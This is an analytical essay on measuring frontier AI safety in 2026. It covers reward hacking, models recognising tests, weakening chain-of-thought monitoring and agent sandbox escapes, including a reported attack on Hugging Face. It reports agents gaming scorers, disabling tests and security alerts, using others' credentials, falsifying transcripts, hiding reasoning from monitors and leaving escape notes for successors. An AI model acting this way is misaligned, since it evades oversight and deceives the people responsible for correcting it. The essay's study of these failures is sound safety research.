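Outside testers have had trouble even measuring models' ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR produced three incompatible estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and cautioned that the figures were not robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A company that had promised stronger safeguards at a particular time horizon might have been unable to tell whether Sol had reached it.

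Loopholes can distort a score in the other direction. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives reward hacking rates from Gray Swan, an independent testing startup. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the testers discard those tasks. None of these is clearly the right measure of ability, because the model might have completed some of the 20 if cheating had been impossible.

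Developers can treat doubt as a reason for caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same with Astra before it settled on a Critical rating. This is sensible, but it makes matching safeguards to capability more expensive than it looks. If testers can rarely rule out a dangerous ability, most new models will need strong safeguards, and lighter ones will save money mainly on models far behind the frontier.

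### From good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but whether its behaviour is good depends on how often it behaves a certain way, which varies with the situations it encounters.

Two sets of tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests with tempting targets, Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems will install.

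Both results may be correct. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they combine a model's willingness to attack with its skill. AISI would have got about the same figures if both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, with Astra completing 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%. The two sets of tests also put the models in different situations. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to leave other systems alone, and in AISI's simulation it often didn't. The combined figure is arguably better for a release decision, because only successful attacks harm victims.

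Many safety tests also consist of one request and one reply, whereas real users keep talking. In a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard described, Anthropic argued that such tests can miss problems that develop during a conversation. Its example was a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Anthropic has another model play the user, and fails the model under test if any reply is inappropriate. A model that gives a bad reply 2% of the time would fail about 33% of 20-reply conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰), if the replies are independent.

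Anthropic also objected to counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test but would fail people who need a kind answer and directions to human help. The programs that grade replies also make mistakes, such as passing a reply that contains harmful information because it includes a warning. Testers can fix much of this with longer conversations and better grading. Gray Swan's tests of disguised malicious instructions suggest that no current model's safeguards work every time.

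### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix. If a model behaves well in the share r of tests that it recognises and fails at its true rate f in the rest, testers observe a failure rate of (1 − r) × f. A model that recognises 80% of tests and would misbehave in 5% of real cases therefore misbehaves in only 1% of tests. If n tests of such a model produce no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 15/n instead of 3/n, because only the unrecognised fifth of the tests could have revealed a failure.

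Testers could correct for this by dividing the observed rate by 1 − r, if they knew r. Small errors in r matter more as recognition becomes more common. The correction is a factor of five when r is 80% and a factor of ten when r is 90%. At 100%, the tests provide no information about unobserved behaviour.

Recognition of tests can increase quickly during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines reasoning in which a model takes its own situation into account, for example by considering whether it is in a test. Over one training run, the frequency of such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures cover only the reasoning that the model wrote down, so they leave out any awareness it did not express. They also don't show whether the model's behaviour changed.

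To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. In an earlier experiment reported by The Decoder, a model took more covert actions when researchers removed signs of test awareness from its chain of thought, and fewer when they added them. Anthropic instead suppressed a pattern inside a model associated with being tested. According to a system card passage quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above that of Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, both already on sale. The two experiments support the worry that tests can make a model look better than it is.

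Awareness of being tested is common in newer models from several companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic looks for it with tools that read a model's internal state, and a second model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

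cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the system card for Mythos 5.2 offered little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint. A reader who knows that awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts still cannot tell whether the published rate of misbehaviour is too low, too high or about right.

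The direction of the difference between tests and real use is less obvious than the arithmetic above implies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in an OpenAI safety test with the same models in real use. The test checked whether an agent heeds a warning it comes across during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

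The models often recognized the test, but many misunderstood its purpose. They wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of tests, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to heed warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. That guess could make ignoring the warning look like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it.

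Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models in one kind of test, and matched tests to real cases only approximately. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which looked at different behaviour. But it means a developer cannot correct for models' awareness of being tested by simply multiplying its test results by some factor, because the error may go either way.

A test that makes models look worse than they are can mislead developers, even though it errs on the side of caution. Developers also use tests to choose between versions of a model and to check whether a fix worked. If a new version scores higher only because it is better at guessing the test's purpose, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has become more careful.

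### What a model writes while it reasons

Much of this evidence comes from the chain of thought, which is becoming less reliable. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests but mentions this in only a quarter of those cases. A tester who reads its reasoning would estimate recognition at 20% and multiply the observed failure rate by 1.25 instead of five. If a later version mentioned tests less often, the tester could not tell from the text whether it recognised fewer of them or just wrote about them less.

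AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in its tests before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. As the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor has to rely more on actions and may recognise a harmful plan only after the agent has started to carry it out. OpenAI's tests showed the same trend from Sol to Astra, and Pachocki expects auditing to get worse as models improve.

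The chain of thought is still useful, but mainly when it contains something bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Reasoning like this is strong evidence of a problem, but developers who want to release a model normally rely on innocent-looking reasoning, which is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, one claim Apollo will examine inside OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. If that claim fails, other findings that depend on reading the chain of thought would also become less convincing.

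### From known risks to unknown ones

The known dangers that testers choose to check are not a random sample of all dangers, so good results on them may not extend to the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature, partly because what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, tools and the other software it works with. It also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

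An unknown risk can be mundane. Infobae describes an incident at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to include security notifications too, and switched off the alerts meant to monitor it. A tester looking for hidden goals or malicious users would probably not have thought to test for this.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes how it combines three methods of measurement, whose strengths differ.

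| Method | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static tests, which repeat a fixed set of tasks | Comparing generations of models and checking whether a fix worked | Dangers outside the set, and how far the model adapts to the test |
| Observation during training and use | Seeing how a model behaves in real work | Problems that monitors miss, or that have not happened yet |
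| Adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures | Finding problems that the other methods overlook | How often those problems occur in real work |

The audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that stood in their way, inventing records without telling the user, and trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. But RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, noted in its summary of the post that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, so an audit may find nothing because it was too short. When an audit does find a problem, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and the developer still has to decide whether it is rare or common.

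Developers can test for a failure once it has happened. OpenAI turned the failures it found during limited staff use of one model into tests, and reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is some of the best evidence that a well-designed test can predict behaviour in use. OpenAI says the tests were predictive because they resembled real work in variety and length. However, this evidence covers only failures similar to those OpenAI had already seen during staff use.

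### Scoring the predictions

Developers could check how well their tests work by recording their predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI already has a method for making such predictions, called Deployment Simulation, which uses recent production data to predict how often a new model will behave badly, including in rare ways. OpenAI has also used the results to find blind spots in its other tests. Real conversations look less like a test than invented ones, though a model may still detect the test if the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent. The conversations also come from people using an older model, and a more capable one may attract different users or more ambitious requests from the same users.

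Outsiders have little chance to check such predictions. As OpenAI points out, user conversations are private, so often only the company that built a frontier model can see the most informative evidence about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) describes a partial remedy, a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests that will cover deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce could recommend better tests in that time, but six weeks is too short to follow a model from the first predictions about it through months of public use.

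For a fuller check, the developer would register its predictions with an outside body before release. For each type of failure, it would state the rate expected in use, a range around that rate, the period covered and the safeguards in place. For example, a developer might give a 90% chance that an agent will falsely claim success in between 1% and 3% of coding sessions over the next three months. Zhang measured severe false claims of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, so such failures are common enough to count. Over 20 predictions made with 90% confidence, about 18 of the true rates should fall within the stated ranges. If only 11 did, the developer's ranges would be far too narrow, and a regulator would have reason to demand wider safety margins next time.

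Someone other than the developer should count the failures and read a random sample of sessions instead of relying on reported incidents, because a model that hides its failures well would otherwise have a good record. The record would also cover only models that developers chose to release, so nobody would learn whether a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, would have done as much harm as its tests suggested.

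Catastrophes are too rare for the method to score predictions about them directly, but it could score predictions about the steps that might lead to one, such as attempts to leave a sandbox or use someone else's credentials. Monitors stop some of these attempts before they do damage, so developers could check their forecasts without waiting for a disaster.

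## Does the danger begin before release?

In 2026, OpenAI models left their sandboxes and used other people's credentials while still in training or testing. The model that drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so no check at release would have applied to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

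### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI explained in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it had switched off some safeguards for these hacking tests to measure the models' full ability. It relied on containment instead. OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own sandbox, with an internal service to supply any software packages it needed. But all the agents shared that service, and they escaped through it.

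There were warnings for two months. On 8 May an agent that could not finish its task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through the service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and more agents soon found the notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the service to communicate, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy use by agents crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found a new way out the next day.

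Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed first, shut them out, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after its agents had reached the internet, and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

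Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. The alert of 27 June worked, but people then made the wrong decision, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer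 to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Few testers would have anticipated that agents would attack another company to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such records to monitor a model.

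Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents they studied behaved, but it doesn't provide any evidence that OpenAI has removed the causes.

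### Three companies, then another escape

In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, and in September it disclosed another incident. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models in the July cases were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that switching off cyber safeguards was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones.

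Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because a classifier that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. But safety then depends entirely on containment. OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, so in that respect its customers were better protected than Hugging Face was.

After July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume only after a separate assessment. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by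 no longer letting staff keep watching by default.

OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and ask a public chatbot a question. This time monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is much faster than the earlier 11 days, though the September escape was also much simpler.

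OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a live attack because OpenAI already knew what had happened, and recorded agents cannot change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor.

During the 11-day pause that followed the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its containment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

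On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Both accounts can be true, because a way around monitoring can work even if it is hard to find.

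### Inside the company and outside it

Internal deployment is safer than release in some ways. A few thousand employees are less likely to include a determined criminal than millions of customers. The developer runs the computers, keeps the records and can switch the model off without breaking anyone else's product. OpenAI switched off a model built to work alone for long periods when it kept looking for ways around its restrictions. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a barrier. This one posted on public pages of GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions limited it to Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

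An internal model can be less protected than a public one, however. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Researchers also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's refusals. A dishonest employee, or a hacker with an employee's account, could misuse one of these without first tricking it into complying. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the July attack to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight.

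Internal models also help build their successors. A model that writes research code could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Researchers would struggle to tell this from an ordinary mistake, since nobody knows the right answer to an open research question. The harm could then pass into later models. Transformer cites a Reuters report that one OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Such notes don't prove that the model had a lasting plan, but they could influence later models even if it didn't.

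Outsiders see little of this. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. When Transformer wrote in July, California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier AI safety in effect. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard. One reading of the law, quoted by Transformer, is that OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally deployed models only "in some cases".

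Release is still the right time to check for misuse by the public, because that is when the public gets access, but it is too late for a first check on theft, escape or sabotage of research. Withholding a model also doesn't end its influence. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest with users about its actions, but hopes to train later models from the same base, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

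### Moving the gate earlier

In 2024, before the incidents, Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, including to train, as well as to deploy. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps in that direction in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | What it holds up | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training, 28 September | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | "Initial guidelines", with a formal framework still to come |
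| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | A single voluntary decision |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced 30 November | Use of a newly trained model for research on its successors | Voluntary |

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then writes a "dissent report", looking for holes in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The dissent report is close to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Once training is under way, it pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. 卜 adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI would prepare to pause all affected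 runs if a new problem undermined the safety case.

卜 presents these as formal red lines, although OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. On 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process, which suggests progress but doesn't show how complete they are. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, so OpenAI has to review those separately. Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

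The single veto is the most promising part because one doubter can stop a run. Its weakness is that everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI would make senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and include safety in their performance reviews, which may help if those reviews reward them for stopping an expensive run.

Anthropic's delay depends less on a written argument. The company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur. Before adopting a major new training method, it also assesses whether the method would make models harder to monitor. In his essay, Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it could still drop them.

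The 14-day wait addresses the risk to successors, and its value depends on how quickly problems appear. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the first note on 12 May and the sightings by an internal team around 26 May, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped what the notes meant. OpenAI's monitoring has improved since, so two weeks might now reveal more. That is still short for a model that works on tasks lasting days, and a proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would allow far more testing.

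### Judging a model that does not exist

One objection to requiring a safety check before pretraining is that the developer has no model to test yet, and forecasts of its abilities may be badly wrong. Demanding strict proof of safety at that point could block every new model, while a lenient standard would lead developers to document guesses.

Supporters can reply that inspectors at an early gate would assess the laboratory. They can check whether the training cluster is connected to the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether someone responds to alerts overnight, all without a theory of how the future model will think. Anthropic's delay fits this reply well, since much of the work during it concerns the security of the company's systems.

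But the reply only partly succeeds, because a sandbox that holds a weak hacker may not hold a strong one. In July the agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. A developer therefore still has to forecast ability, though the forecast can be rougher if the developer builds in a wide margin.

The number of agents matters as well as their skill. If containment stops 999 of every 1,000 escape attempts and monitors catch 95% of the rest, one attempt in 20,000 succeeds unnoticed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At these rates, if 40,000 agents tried once each, about two would escape unnoticed. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in July they were not, because agents shared what they had learned and one discovery helped hundreds of others.

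The objection is much weaker once pretraining is over, because a model then exists. In its guidelines, OpenAI proposes using checkpoints, saved versions of the model from partway through a run, to attack the sandbox meant to hold later versions. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue or change a run. A safety case can therefore cover one short stretch of training at a time, with new tests before the next. Containment is no longer enough when staff want to use the model for real work, because they have to give it some access outside the sandbox. Someone then also has to judge the model's behaviour, which brings in all the difficulties of testing.

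### What would count as success

A low number of incidents would be weak evidence that early gates work. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the count could rise even as safety improved. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing past records. A low count could also mean that agents had become better at hiding. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

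Recording who notices an escape first would be more informative. The victim noticed first in July and the developer in September. If developers consistently detected escapes before anyone outside was harmed, and outside assessors confirmed the times from tamper-proof records, that would be evidence that monitoring works.

Developers could also stage escapes without warning the staff who watch for them. If the staff caught 60 out of 60, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they miss would be about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 staged escapes with no misses. The staged escapes would have to include methods the monitors' designers had not seen, or the result would be weak evidence that staff could catch an escape by a new method.

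To show that its reviewers have real influence over training runs, a company could publish how many runs they delayed, changed or vetoed, and why. A long series of approvals might mean that every case was sound, or that nobody dared to object. Dissent reports would help outsiders tell which, especially if an assessor could compare the warnings in them with what later happened in the run.

It is hardest to establish whether a fix removed the cause of the misbehaviour. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether the planned countermeasures would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Apollo's work inside OpenAI covers part of this. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo will test, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert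 safeguards. If Apollo found such an incentive, OpenAI could remove it and train again. If a model of similar ability then made fewer escape attempts, that would be better evidence that the danger had shrunk than a stronger sandbox would be.

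## Are developers overconfident, and how do they answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests in environments they wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. Critics see such mistakes as a sign of overconfidence, which means holding or stating a belief more firmly than the evidence, or one's record of past predictions, supports. They may mean that developers' predictions are wrong more often than their stated confidence implies, that their conclusions go further than their evidence, or that their leaders discount warnings from staff. A company could do one of these without doing the others.

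### Do their predictions fail too often?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. To check this, outsiders need to know what probabilities she gave, how many predictions she made and how they turned out.

Outsiders know only some of the outcomes for test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's agents got out of their environment through a shared service in July, and another of its models got out in September. Neither company's accounts of these incidents give a probability that the environments were sealed or the number in use. A developer that is 99% sure each environment is sealed should expect about three leaks among 300. If it had only 30 environments, and leaks were independent, the chance of three or more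 leaks would be about one in 300, so that many leaks would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

The companies' behaviour suggests they were almost certain that containment would hold. Both had switched off other safeguards for their hacking tests and relied on containment, which is reasonable only if it almost never fails.

Other errors went the opposite way. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in a safety test than in real use, so a developer who trusted the test would have expected too much misbehaviour. Some outside experts were too sure that progress would be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, conceded in September that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. OpenAI warned in August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and confirmed the rating three weeks later. Developers who expected fast progress have predicted capability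 better than these critics, but that is little evidence that they can predict whether their safeguards will work.

Developers also make forecasts that nobody can score. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The time frame makes this more precise than most warnings, but the word "could" makes it almost impossible to refute. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, he can still say that it might have. He could fix this by giving a probability for a defined event, such as AI agents controlling 100,000 computers without permission for a month.

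### Do their conclusions go beyond the evidence?

Anthropic has published risk ratings that outsiders can compare. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "Very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September.

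Anthropic's "very low" rating was probably too confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light, and those incidents involved models that Anthropic had already built and assessed. A rising rating alone does not prove that the earlier ones were wrong, because each covered more capable models than the last, but Anthropic did not give capability as the reason for this change. Changing the rating was still the right response, and a developer that never changed its ratings would be more worrying.

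A clearer case concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, and it revised its past rating for this danger. During those months, the company's conclusion depended partly on a safeguard that was not working as the company believed.

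Some of the tests behind the ratings are also no longer useful, because models score so well on tests of whether they can work alone that the results don't separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. In July, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic was "going on vibes" instead. Anthropic does have other measures, and in September it reported that they did not show AI doubling the pace of the company's development for a sustained period. But in November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both findings could be correct if extra staff and computing power account for some of the increase. However, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that it is hard to say exactly how much of the increase comes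 from AI, so the evidence does not support a firm conclusion that the company is below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe harmful tendencies in most situations without anyone knowing. Of the four arguments supporting this conclusion, two make such tendencies "unlikely" and two make them only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion may be justified, since several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and each argument starts from even odds. If the four arguments are independent, together they lower the chance to about 3%. If they all assume that the model is not hiding its abilities, the chance could remain near 20%.

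### What the outside graders found

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. An A is worth 4.0 points and a C is worth 2.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
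| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

The other six companies did worse, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each of the nine got its lowest grade, or tied its lowest, in existential safety, which covers a company's strategy and research for preventing the most extreme harms. The panel also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct.

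These grades are useful mainly because the graders do not work for the companies. They measure practices, though, and a company with poor practices is overconfident only if it thinks they are good. Small differences between grades mean little, because the graders chose their own weights and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by missing the boundary by 0.02 points. The institute that chose the graders campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The grades cover evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and before either company offered outsiders continuing access.

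### Do leaders discount warnings from staff?

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

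Mills had more than two dozen sources but named none of them, and she published no test data. Her report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of how common the worry is, because the companies employ thousands of people and those who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some sources may not have been employees. The claim about hidden reasoning fits what the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI have published about models becoming harder to monitor. Nobody outside the companies can check the claim that some models are impossible to control.

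The companies did not dispute the danger in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models. His announcement suggests that Anthropic's leaders share at least some of their staff's concern, but it doesn't show how they respond to a warning they disagree with.

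Warnings can also fail before they reach leaders, as the agents' notes did at OpenAI before the July attack. Or leaders may hear a warning and overrule it, which is why the Index's panel wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

A company could test the charge of overconfidence by asking its safety staff and its executives the same questions in an anonymous survey and publishing the results. If executives put the chance of a serious escape in the next six months at 2% and the staff's median was 20%, outsiders would see how much the two groups disagreed. Once the outcomes of several such questions were known, they would also see which group's forecasts were usually more accurate.

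### Admitting doubt and adding layers

Developers reply that they already admit how uncertain they are. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later helped write Anthropic's pilot risk report, gave the best defence of working from rough knowledge. He argued that mature methods could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, much as they do with products. He asked critics to judge companies less on the rigour of their first version than on how often they revised it and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed.

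Anthropic does fairly well by that standard. Its August report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In April Anthropic admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming facts. But a revision can also weaken a promise, as Anthropic's did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

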